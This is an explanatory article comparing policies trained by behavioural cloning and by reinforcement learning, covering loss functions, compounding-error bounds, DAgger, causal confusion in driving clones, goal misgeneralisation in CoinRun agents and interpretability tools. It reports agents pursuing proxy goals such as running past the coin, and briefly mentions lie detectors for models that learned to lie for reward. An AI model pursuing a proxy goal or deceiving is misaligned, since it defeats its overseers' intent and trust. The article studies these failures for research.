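# Behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning: how the resulting policies differ, and whether analysis of one holds for the other

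## Two ways to train a policy, and what it means for an analysis to transfer

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent could take next, given what the agent observes. In most modern systems, the rule is a neural network. In a self-driving car, it turns camera images into steering. In a chess program, it turns a position into a probability for every legal move, and in a language model, it turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one).

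Engineers train such networks in two main ways. In behavioural cloning, they record someone doing the task and train the network to predict the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), they let the network act, score the results, and adjust it so that actions with good results become more probable. Many current systems are trained first with cloning and then with RL.

Interpretability researchers study how trained networks produce their outputs, and often develop a tool on only one of these two kinds of network. The tool, or a discovery made with it, may not carry over to the other kind. The two training methods use different information, apply it to different situations, and in some very simple cases provably produce different behaviour.

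### What each method optimises

The expert is the agent, human or not, that supplies the recordings. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use "demonstration" only for a recording that holds both the states the expert passed through and the actions it took there. A reward is a number the agent receives after a step. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode, which some papers write as T and others as H.

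Write π(a|s) for the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s. Behavioural cloning minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives as the standard loss for policies that output probabilities:

loss = average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs (s, a)

If the policy gives a demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, that action adds 0.11 to the sum. At 0.1 it adds 2.3, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

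Reinforcement learning maximises the expected return when π itself chooses the actions. Policy-gradient methods do this by sampling actions from the policy and changing the weights to raise log π(a|s) in proportion to the return that followed. For language models, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set the two update directions side by side. With x for a prompt and y for a response, they are:

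supervised fine-tuning: average of ∇log π(y|x), with y taken from the dataset

reinforcement learning: average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x), with y sampled from the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example responses, so it is behavioural cloning applied to text. Both lines contain the term ∇log π(y|x). They differ in where y comes from and in whether a score multiplies the term.

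A clone learns which action the expert chose in the states the expert reached. It doesn't learn how good that choice was or how the alternatives would have turned out. A reward-trained policy gets a score for its own actions, in states it reached itself, and has to discover better actions by trying them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say this takes thousands or millions of steps. Cloning takes fewer, but they note that clones generally aren't designed to outperform their expert.

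Jiang and colleagues also show that SFT can be written as a special case of RL. If a response sampled from the model gets a reward of 1/π(y|x) when it matches the demonstration and zero otherwise, the policy gradient equals the SFT gradient. From this they argue that training on both objectives reduces to the RL objective. The algebra is right, but the reward is odd because it depends on whether a response matches the demonstration and how probable the model makes it, not on a judgement of its quality. Less probable demonstrated responses get larger rewards, so one with probability 0.1 gets 10, while one with probability 0.9 gets about 1.1.

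### A choice between two actions

Suppose demonstrators face the same choice many times. They pick A 60% of the time and B 40%. A gives a reward of 1 and B gives a reward of 0.8.

If the clone picks A with probability p, its average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). This loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. A policy that picked A 99% of the time would have a loss of 1.85. The clone therefore reproduces the 60/40 split and earns an average reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, the same as the demonstrators.

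A pure reward maximiser has the objective p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1, so it always picks A. The gap between the two rewards affects only how quickly the policy reaches that point, and it would still end up always picking A if B's reward were 0.999. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected-return objective itself causes this pull towards a single outcome, and that the penalties engineers add only work against it.

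The usual penalty is a KL term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes, measures how far a distribution p has moved from a distribution q. Start from the clone and maximise expected reward minus τ times KL(policy‖clone), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the solution:

π(a) = clone(a) · exp(reward(a)/τ) / Z

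Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With τ = 0.1, the weights are 0.6 · e¹⁰ for A and 0.4 · e⁸ for B, a ratio of about 11 to 1, so the policy picks A about 92% of the time and its average reward is 0.98. (The match between this 92% and the clone's average reward of 0.92 is a coincidence.) With τ = 1, it picks A only 65% of the time.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update. The clone gives prior odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of A, and the evidence from the reward multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4. On this interpretation, a reward-trained policy is still the clone's distribution, reweighted by the reward.

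The lemma implies that any action with nonzero probability in the starting policy keeps a nonzero probability afterwards, so the penalty rules out total collapse. But that probability can be very small, and at τ = 0.01 the policy picks B only about once in 700 million choices.

Cloning tends to spread a policy over everything the demonstrators do, while KL-penalised reward training tends to concentrate it. Cloning minimises KL(demonstrators‖policy), and *TMPO* (2026) explains that this penalty goes to infinity wherever the demonstrators have some probability and the policy has almost none. A derivation in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) shows that KL-penalised reward training amounts to minimising the reverse divergence, KL(policy‖target), where the target is the reweighted clone. In this direction, an outcome the policy never produces adds no penalty. With two actions,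 the policy can match its target exactly and the direction makes no difference, but it matters when the network cannot match the target. For example, if drivers pass an obstacle half the time on the left and half on the right, and the network can output only one bell curve over steering angles, minimising the first divergence gives a wide curve centred on the obstacle, while minimising the second gives a narrow curve on one side.

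### Errors that compound

In a task with many steps, unlike a single-step task, each action changes what the policy observes afterwards. This causes a problem for behavioural cloning that its training loss does not measure. If a cloned driving policy drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches a situation that rarely appears in recordings of good drivers. It has little training data there, so it makes more errors and drifts further.

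Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. If a clone disagrees with the expert at a rate ε on the expert's own states, and each step's cost is between 0 and 1, the clone's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound is quadratic because there are T chances to make the first mistake, and up to T bad steps may follow it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, isolated errors would add 0.1 to the total cost, whereas the bound allows 10. Doubling the horizon raises these figures to 0.2 and 40.

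Errors can compound in the way the bound allows. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor learns to predict each element of a sequence from the correct previous element, but then has to use its own outputs instead. With the same ε and T, the formula for that example gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if each error stayed isolated.

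Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes the states in the training data. The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round, the current policy runs, the expert labels every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the policy trains again on all the data gathered so far. The excess cost is then bounded by uTε, with ε now measured on the learner's own states. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. It is small when a driver can quickly steer back, but when one error means driving off a cliff, it can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

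Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space. Plain cloning from a human player did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track at all. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never included Mario pressed up against one, and the clone regularly got stuck in that position. In a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, plain cloning scored 83.6% and DAgger 85.5%. The policy's past output affects only a small part of its next input in this task, and the gap is correspondingly small.

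Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic penalty, long the standard argument against cloning, is not inherent in the method. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Summing −log π(a|s) along a trajectory therefore gives the trajectory's negative log-probability, up to a constant. Minimising the log loss thus fits the expert's distribution over complete trajectories, and classical statistical results bound the error of such a fit.

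Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result in terms of the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With n demonstrated trajectories, |Π| candidate policies and a failure probability δ, the distance between clone and expert is at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall in return is at most about R times that, where R is the largest possible return. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is 0.018 times R, up to a constant factor. The horizon affects this bound only through R. If the return is a single mark for a right or wrong answer, the bound is the same for 10 steps as for 10,000. If every step can earn a point, R equals the horizon, so the bound grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically.

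This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate per step as given. With a fixed number of demonstrations, longer trajectories contain more labelled steps, so the error per step, ε, falls roughly as 1/T and T²ε grows only like T.

Foster and colleagues need to assume that the network can represent the expert's policy and that the demonstrations come from the expert whose return the clone has to match. Much of the recent theory is about what happens when these assumptions fail.

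In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the learner's network. Their experts were RL-trained policies with two hidden layers of 64 units, in four small control tasks from the Gymnasium library. Learners with 64 units per layer did well with both cloning and DAgger. Both methods got worse as the width fell towards 2, so querying the expert on-policy (on states the learner itself visits) did not by itself prevent the decline. Their algorithm OVI, which also queries the expert on-policy, performed well at every width. It learns to match the expert's return rather than its exact actions. They prove that without on-policy queries, no method can match the expert's return efficiently in general when all it can represent is the expert's value function, meaning the expected return from each action.

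The expert may also have information that the learner lacks. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies that had only a few recent observations to copy experts with access to the simulator's internal state. Copying did worse relative to direct RL as they added more noise to the motors. Their theory links this to random dynamics, under which recent observations may not be enough to determine the body's state.

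Cloning does even worse when the demonstrations are noisy. Suppose the expert acts at random in a fraction η of steps and the learner has to match the clean expert. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings cloning needs then grows roughly as (1 − η) to the power −H. At η = 0.05, that factor is about 170 for 100 steps and about 28,000 for 200. If the learner can query the same noisy expert on its own states, the requirement grows only polynomially in H. Their experiments on modular addition and on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are consistent with this. On-policy training did much better under heavy noise but had no clear advantage with a clean expert.

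Cloning has a further difficulty in robotics, where actions are continuous. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), a clone's error can grow exponentially with the horizon H even in apparently benign systems, whereas with discrete tokens it grows at most polynomially. Engineers reduce the problem by action chunking, in which the policy predicts k actions at once and executes them all before observing again. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), this lowers the worst-case growth from 2^H to (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 steps in chunks of five, that is a drop from about a million to 1,296. A policy that simply acts on old observations gets the same reduction.

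Reward training is not always the better method. *Physical AI* points to tasks that policies cloned from human demonstrations solved and the RL methods in the same comparison did not. The size of the difference between the two kinds of policy depends on the network, the expert and the action space, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

### Forms between copying and reward

Most real training falls between pure behavioural cloning and pure reinforcement learning. We can place a method by whose outputs it trains on and what signal it attaches to them.

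| Form of training | Outputs it trains on | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, SFT | The expert's recordings | The demonstrated action |
| Distillation | A teacher network's outputs | The teacher's choices or its full probabilities |
| DAgger, on-policy distillation | The learner's own | What the expert or teacher would do there |
| Return-conditioned imitation | Recordings of mixed quality | The recorded action, with the return as an extra input |
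| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Recorded pairs of responses | Which of the two a judge preferred |
| Offline RL | Recordings | The recorded rewards |
| Online RL | The learner's own | Reward |
| Cloning followed by RL | Recordings, then the learner's own | The demonstrated action, then reward |

Distillation trains a student network on the outputs of a teacher. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish it from imitation by the label, which is the teacher's whole distribution (a soft label) in distillation and only the action the expert took in imitation. In the two-action example, ten recorded choices might be seven A and three B, so a clone would learn 70/30, whereas a single soft label gives 60/40 exactly. Work on language models uses the term more loosely, often to mean ordinary SFT on text a teacher has written.

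Return-conditioned imitation is supervised learning in which the policy also receives, as an input, the return that followed each recorded action. At test time, the user asks for a high return. Asked for a return of 1, the policy in the example picks A every time, though it is still trained with a cloning loss. The method fails when returns depend on luck. If we add an action C that gives a return of 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, a policy asked for a return of 2 picks C, whose average return is 0.2.

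Offline RL uses the recorded rewards to estimate what each action is worth, then favours the best, without any new trials. In the example, it finds A. The data contain no evidence about unrecorded actions, so most of these methods keep the policy close to the data.

DPO starts by solving the KL-penalised solution given earlier for the reward, which gives τ · log(π(a)/clone(a)) plus a constant. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO adjusts the policy directly until the difference between the two responses' τ · log(π(a)/clone(a)) terms fits the recorded preferences. In the earlier example, this difference is 0.1 × [log(0.917/0.6) − log(0.083/0.4)] = 0.2, which matches the difference in reward between A and B. DPO takes its objective from reward maximisation but trains on fixed recordings, as cloning does.

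Language models are commonly trained with cloning followed by RL. Jiang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as SFT followed by reward training, usually with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. A structure inside the final policy may therefore have formed in either stage.

### Tools for studying a policy

A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, trained to predict a given fact from a network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce for one input. In chess, for example, a probe might predict whether the king is under attack. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A flexible enough probe can also learn to work out the fact itself, so careful studies train the same kind of probe on an untrained network as a control.

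Ablation and activation patching test whether a network uses a component. In ablation, the researcher sets the component's activation to zero, or to its average, and records how the output changes. In patching, the researcher replaces the activation with the one the component has on a second input. If the output moves towards what the network produces for that second input, the component carries some of the difference between the two inputs.

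Steering adds a vector to the activations while the network runs. The vector is often the average activation on inputs with some property minus the average on inputs without it. If adding the vector reliably changes behaviour as expected, that is evidence that the network represents the property along the vector's direction, at least well enough for steering along it to control the behaviour.

Model diffing compares a trained network's internals with those of the network it started from, which suits cloning followed by RL particularly well.

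Behavioural tests study a policy without examining or altering its internals. The tester creates situations where competing explanations predict different actions. For example, if two buttons show the payoffs for A and B, the tester can swap the labels and see whether the policy's choices follow them. Such tests can also expose causal confusion, in which a clone relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them.

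The cloning loss contains no payoffs, so representing an action's value helps a clone only to the extent that value helps predict what the demonstrators do, which may be a large extent if they are skilled. A policy trained purely on reward benefits from representing whatever separates better actions from worse ones, but gains nothing from representing that people choose A 60% of the time rather than 70%. These tools should therefore find that the two networks represent much of the same information about the task, but differ in what they represent about people's habits and the values of actions. This is an inference from the training objectives, and networks often represent things that their loss did not strictly require.

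### Three senses of transfer

"The analysis transfers" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A method transfers if it can be applied to both kinds of policy and gives meaningful output on each. A linear probe can be run on nearly any network because it needs only activations and labels, so whether it transfers depends on whether it beats its control on both kinds of policy.

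A finding transfers if what the tool reveals in one kind of policy is also true of the other. Suppose patching shows that a cloned driver brakes because of a few units that respond to brake lights. If patching shows that an RL-trained driver brakes because of an estimate of distance, then patching works on both networks, but the finding does not transfer.

Reliability transfers if a tool's measured success rate on one kind of policy predicts its success rate on the other. A probe that catches 90% of false statements by a model trained on examples of lying might catch 50% from a model that learned to lie because lying earned reward. Safety work depends on this sense of transfer more than on the others, because researchers often have to test a detector on models they built for the purpose, then use it on models that arose differently.

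Some established practice already assumes that analysis transfers. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used cloning and DAgger to copy neural networks trained by RL into about 40,000 decision trees, linear rules and small networks. A person can read a small tree, but the tree is only an imitation of the original network. Where the two choose the same actions, the tree is a fair description of the network's behaviour, but it offers no evidence about how the network arrives at those actions. On average, the copies also did not match the original networks' scores on simulated robots and Atari games.

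A controlled test needs two policies with the same architecture, task and performance that differ only in their training signal. Matching performance is hard: in the two-action example, the clone earns 0.92 and the reward maximiser earns 1, and more training doesn't close the gap. One option is to train a policy by RL, record its behaviour, and clone the recordings into a fresh network of the same architecture. Viano and colleagues had such pairs at width 64, but they studied returns rather than internals.

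However, policies with equal scores can behave differently. In a synthetic task that the same group built to have many equally good policies, OVI converged on the expert's return while the distance between its trajectories and the expert's stayed constant. Testing internals therefore requires checking actions as well as scores.

Switching from cloning to RL changes both the training signal and the states the network trains on, so an internal difference between the policies could come from either. Policies trained by DAgger help separate the two causes, since they learn from an expert's labels on states they reached themselves. Both policies should also be analysed on the same set of inputs, because if probes are trained on whatever states each policy happens to encounter, the comparison mixes differences between the states with differences between the networks. Finally, two networks trained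 in the same way from different random starting weights also differ internally, so the gap between a clone and an RL policy is meaningful only if it is larger than the gap between two such networks.

Few studies meet all of these conditions. If the architecture, the data or the level of skill also differs, a comparison can still show that a method works on both kinds of policy, but not that the training signal caused a difference in the results. Where nobody has run the analysis on both, we can only argue from the training objectives, as above with values and habits.

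## Test scores that mislead: a driver trained by imitation and a game player trained by reward

Engineers usually judge a clone by how well it predicts the actions in recordings it did not train on, and an RL agent by the reward it earns on new levels of the same game. A policy can do well on either measure while relying on the wrong cue, as long as that cue always occurs with the right one in the test data. Researchers call this failure causal confusion in clones and goal misgeneralisation in RL agents. The standard examples are a car that brakes only when its own brake light is on, and a game character that runs past the coin that earned it every reward in training. These examples involve different tasks and networks, so they allow only a loose comparison. One experiment on a simulated robot comes closer to a controlled comparison.

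### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two clones learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a brake light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. The first clone learns to brake when the light is on, so it drives worse than the second even though it has more information.

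A made-up example shows why the usual test misses this. Suppose a recording has 1,000 time steps and the driver brakes ten times, for 20 steps each time. A policy that brakes whenever the latest image shows the light on is wrong only at the first step of each braking and the first step after it. That is 20 errors, or 98% accuracy, and the policy would score about the same on other recordings of the same driver. A policy that watches the road and misjudges 3% of steps scores only 97%. But when the first policy drives, the light is off at the start, so it doesn't brake, and the light never comes on.

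Statistics on the recordings may not identify the bad cue either. De Haan and colleagues tested this in MountainCar, a small task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They gave a clone the two variables that determine the expert's action, plus the expert's previous action. The previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, which put it between the two real causes, at 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Once they controlled for the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03.

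Their main experiments used MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games. In each, they trained an expert by RL, recorded it, and trained two clones with the same architecture on the same recordings. One clone also received the previous action, either as an extra number in its input or as a digit in the corner of the screen. Both clones reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. The clone with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to reach the other clone's reward, or never reached it. In Pong, it had both lower prediction error and lower reward than the other clone.

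The paper also reprints another group's results for clones that drive in the video game GTA-V. Adding the car's past positions to the input lowered the prediction score from 0.989 to 0.834, where lower is better. But the distance driven fell from 269 to 145, and average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though with a wide spread.

### Finding the right inputs by acting

De Haan and colleagues' remedy has two stages. First, they train one network on inputs with a random subset blanked out, and give it a list of which ones are missing. With n inputs, the network contains 2ⁿ policies, one for each subset. Second, they run some of these policies and record the total reward of each episode. A linear model estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and the algorithm uses those estimates to choose which subset to try next. With 30 inputs, there are about a billion subsets, but the linear model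 has only 31 parameters.

In MountainCar and Hopper, this picked out the true causes within tens of episodes. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the method performed as well as clones that had the same compression but no digit on the screen. When the researchers replaced the numbers it had discarded in Pong with random values, the digit changed but the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

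A second version queries the expert for actions in the states where the subsets disagree most. On MountainCar and Hopper, it earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries, but it did not work on the Atari games. The version that worked best therefore uses reward, though only the total for each episode, to choose between policies that cloning has already produced.

### Clones since 2019

A clone that sees several past frames can work out the previous action even when it isn't drawn on the screen, and may then learn to repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

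Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that causal confusion is still a hazard. Apart from querying an expert, which is expensive, each known case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. They also mention a rival explanation, that the policy's own actions shift the states it encounters, and this shift is the real cause. The brake light fits both explanations, because the shift makes the wrong cue harmful.

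Guo and colleagues prove that more data cannot help in one case. A large robot policy proposes an action b, a human operator overrides it with h, and a small network learns the correction h − b. If the small network also receives b as an input, it can cancel b and substitute its own guess at h. The theorem shows that the best correction networks then correspond exactly to the best networks trained to copy the operator directly, so the small network has to learn the whole task. Calling this "causal confusion" stretches the term, because the proof shows that the small network stops building on the large policy's action, not that it follows a misleading cue. Guo and colleagues fix the problem by withholding b from the small network. With two hours of human data, the full system raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

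Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, ran a test much like the brake-light test on a strong driving clone. The clone's input is a list of objects rather than camera images, so they could move or delete one object at a time. It scored 92.4 on a standard simulator benchmark, slightly above the 91.9 reported for an RL-trained planner. But when they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the clone still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones and left the warning sign, it drove straight at the obstacle. They attribute these failures to training data in which obstacles hardly vary and the expert always changes lanes along much the same path. *LEAD* (2025) also warns that predicting recorded driving well does not guarantee driving well, and reports that driving clones rely too much on the next navigation point.

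One response is to record what the expert looks at. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator, then trained clones to have stronger activations where the person had looked. Their method's improvement over plain cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's on Atari and 76% larger in driving. Gaze data, like de Haan and colleagues' episodes of interaction, adds information that the recorded actions do not contain.

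### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers built to test how well RL agents generalise. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the character starts at the far left, the only reward is a coin at the far right, and obstacles lie in between.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over gaps, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

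The raw rate of coins collected doesn't show this. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time because the coin is often in the way. The remaining 3.6 points could come from the trained agent being better at staying alive, so its score doesn't necessarily mean that it was even partly aiming for the coin.

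Langosco and colleagues also studied what the agent had learned instead. Their training algorithm, PPO, produces both a policy and a value estimate, which predicts future reward. Across 950 images, the value estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept running right and passed through. The policy and the value estimate share most of their network, yet they had learned different substitutes for the coin. A researcher who examined only the value estimate would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

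The paper offers a formal definition to separate this from incompetence. Let τ be the path that the policy follows in the new environment, p_agt(τ) its average probability under policies that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) its average probability under arbitrary fixed rules. The policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14 as a goal-seeker and 30 as a fixed rule, where lower means more likely. A policy that mostly wandered at random scored 72 and 69, so the definition correctly classed it as incompetent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward. It also becomes impractical to compute in large environments. But it doesn't depend on how the policy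 was trained, so researchers could apply it to a clone.

### How often the coin has to move

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it far less often at test time, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

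Two percent is not enough in every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was usually in the top-left corner. The agents kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of their training levels had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests, but about 1% was enough in a third game.

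Their explanation is that always going to the corner loses very little reward in training. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and a policy within 0.01 of it may still ignore the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tried choosing levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so those levels come up more often. The strongest version generalised well even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals, but it needed the exact best return for each level. In the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that return from experience.

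### Inside a CoinRun agent

Before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun agent's internals in *Understanding RL Vision*. They analysed the agent's value estimate using attribution, which divides a network's output into contributions from its activations. Their version scales a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect on the output along the way. They grouped the contributions into a few directions in activation space, some of which clearly corresponded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

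To test this reading, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw direction, and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. The edits were selective but incomplete. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed because of them in 32.2% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them.

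They could find such clear directions only in agents that had trained on many game levels. Their diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. To test it, they trained two agents on each of several numbers of game levels, and two researchers rated the features. The table shows averages for some of these numbers.

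| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All of these agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so it was impossible to tell from the training score which agents had memorised them. The ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

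An interpretable coin detector is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing coins. Hilton and colleagues found a clear coin feature that raised their agent's value estimate. But they note that, because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, a network could divide the credit between them in many ways without changing its output. Langosco and colleagues' agents also trained on 100,000 varied levels and still ran past the coin. The layouts of those levels varied, but the coin's position relative to the end did not.

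### Whether the diversity hypothesis should hold for clones

Hilton and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis holds outside RL. They reason that a network that can succeed by memorising a few levels does not need general features. This reasoning does not depend on reward, and a clone trained on a few levels can memorise them too, so the hypothesis should also apply to cloning.

The evidence from clones fits this but doesn't test it. Gerstenecker and colleagues trace their driver's mistakes to a lack of variety in obstacles, but they did not examine the driver's internal features. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) cites studies of robots that follow written instructions, which found internal features linked to memorised movements. It also says that more data helps these robots only if it includes the relevant kind of variation.

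A clone may need more levels than an RL agent before interpretable features appear, because its data will usually be less diverse for the same number of levels. An RL agent makes many mistakes early in training, so it encounters falls, near misses and dead ends on every level. A clone learns only from its expert's runs, which are much alike if the expert is skilled. Researchers could test this prediction by recording a trained CoinRun agent on 100 to 100,000 levels, training a clone with the same architecture on each set of recordings, and having people rate the features without knowing which network they came from.

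### Why interaction exposes one error and not the other

In the recordings, the brake light comes on at hazards only because the driver brakes for them. Once the clone drives, the light shows whether the clone braked, so it no longer reliably indicates a hazard. Any training in which the policy acts for itself will therefore produce situations where the light is off but the car should brake.

De Haan and colleagues' experiments on Hopper come close to a controlled test of this. They trained some policies by plain cloning and others with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), in which the policy acts and earns reward when a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Including the previous action in the input badly hurt the cloned policies but made no significant difference to those trained with GAIL. GAIL changes both the training signal and the states the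 policy learns from, so we can't tell from this result alone which change matters. But DAgger, which changes only the states, also overcame the problem, although on Hopper it needed tens of thousands of queries to the expert. Training a policy on the states it reaches itself therefore seems to be enough to prevent it, even without reward.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a proof that supports this. When the expert has information that the learner lacks, sequence models trained on their own behaviour can eventually recover the expert's behaviour, while those trained only on recordings come to rely on misleading features.

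In CoinRun, by contrast, the level generator places the coin next to the end wall, and the agent cannot separate them. In 200 million steps, the agent never encountered a level where running to the end and going for the coin earned different rewards, and more steps on the same kind of level would not have helped.

The failure therefore depends on whether the policy's own actions can break the link between the two cues. If this is right, swapping the tasks should swap the failures. A clone of an expert coin collector, recorded only on standard levels, could also learn to run right, and DAgger on those levels would not correct it. A driver trained by RL with a brake light on its dashboard would crash whenever it waited for the light, and would learn not to wait. The experiments above do not test either prediction.

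### Moving the cue

Both kinds of policy can be tested by moving or removing a cue, because this requires only control over the inputs and a record of the actions. To test the driver, one could switch on the brake light on an empty road. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a similar setup to test driving clones, with icons drawn on the camera image that in training match the expert's actions.

The result needs a baseline because the agent collected some coins by accident. A single change may also leave several explanations open. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not aiming for it, but only the test with a permeable wall showed that the agent was heading right rather than towards the wall.

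The tester also has to guess which cue to move, and looking inside the policy can help. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an RL-trained policy that is a readable decision tree. The policy solved its training level, but the tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree.

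Training history can also suggest where to look. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 RL agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, most of them on one object and then another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, in 276 different pairings. A single score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairings held back from the fit. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour. In contrast, an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The preferred cue varies between setups, but Brown and Young could predict their own agents' choices well from a simple model of the training sequence. All their training stages used RL,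 so it remains open whether preferences from a cloning stage would also persist.

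## Small recurrent networks trained on one task in two ways

Neuroscientists often train small neural networks on the tasks they give to animals, then compare the networks' activity with the animals' neural activity. Some have trained the same architecture on the same task twice, once on correct answers and once on reward. This is closer to a controlled comparison than the driver and the coin collector, which differ in both task and architecture. However, "supervised learning" in this field seldom means copying recorded behaviour.

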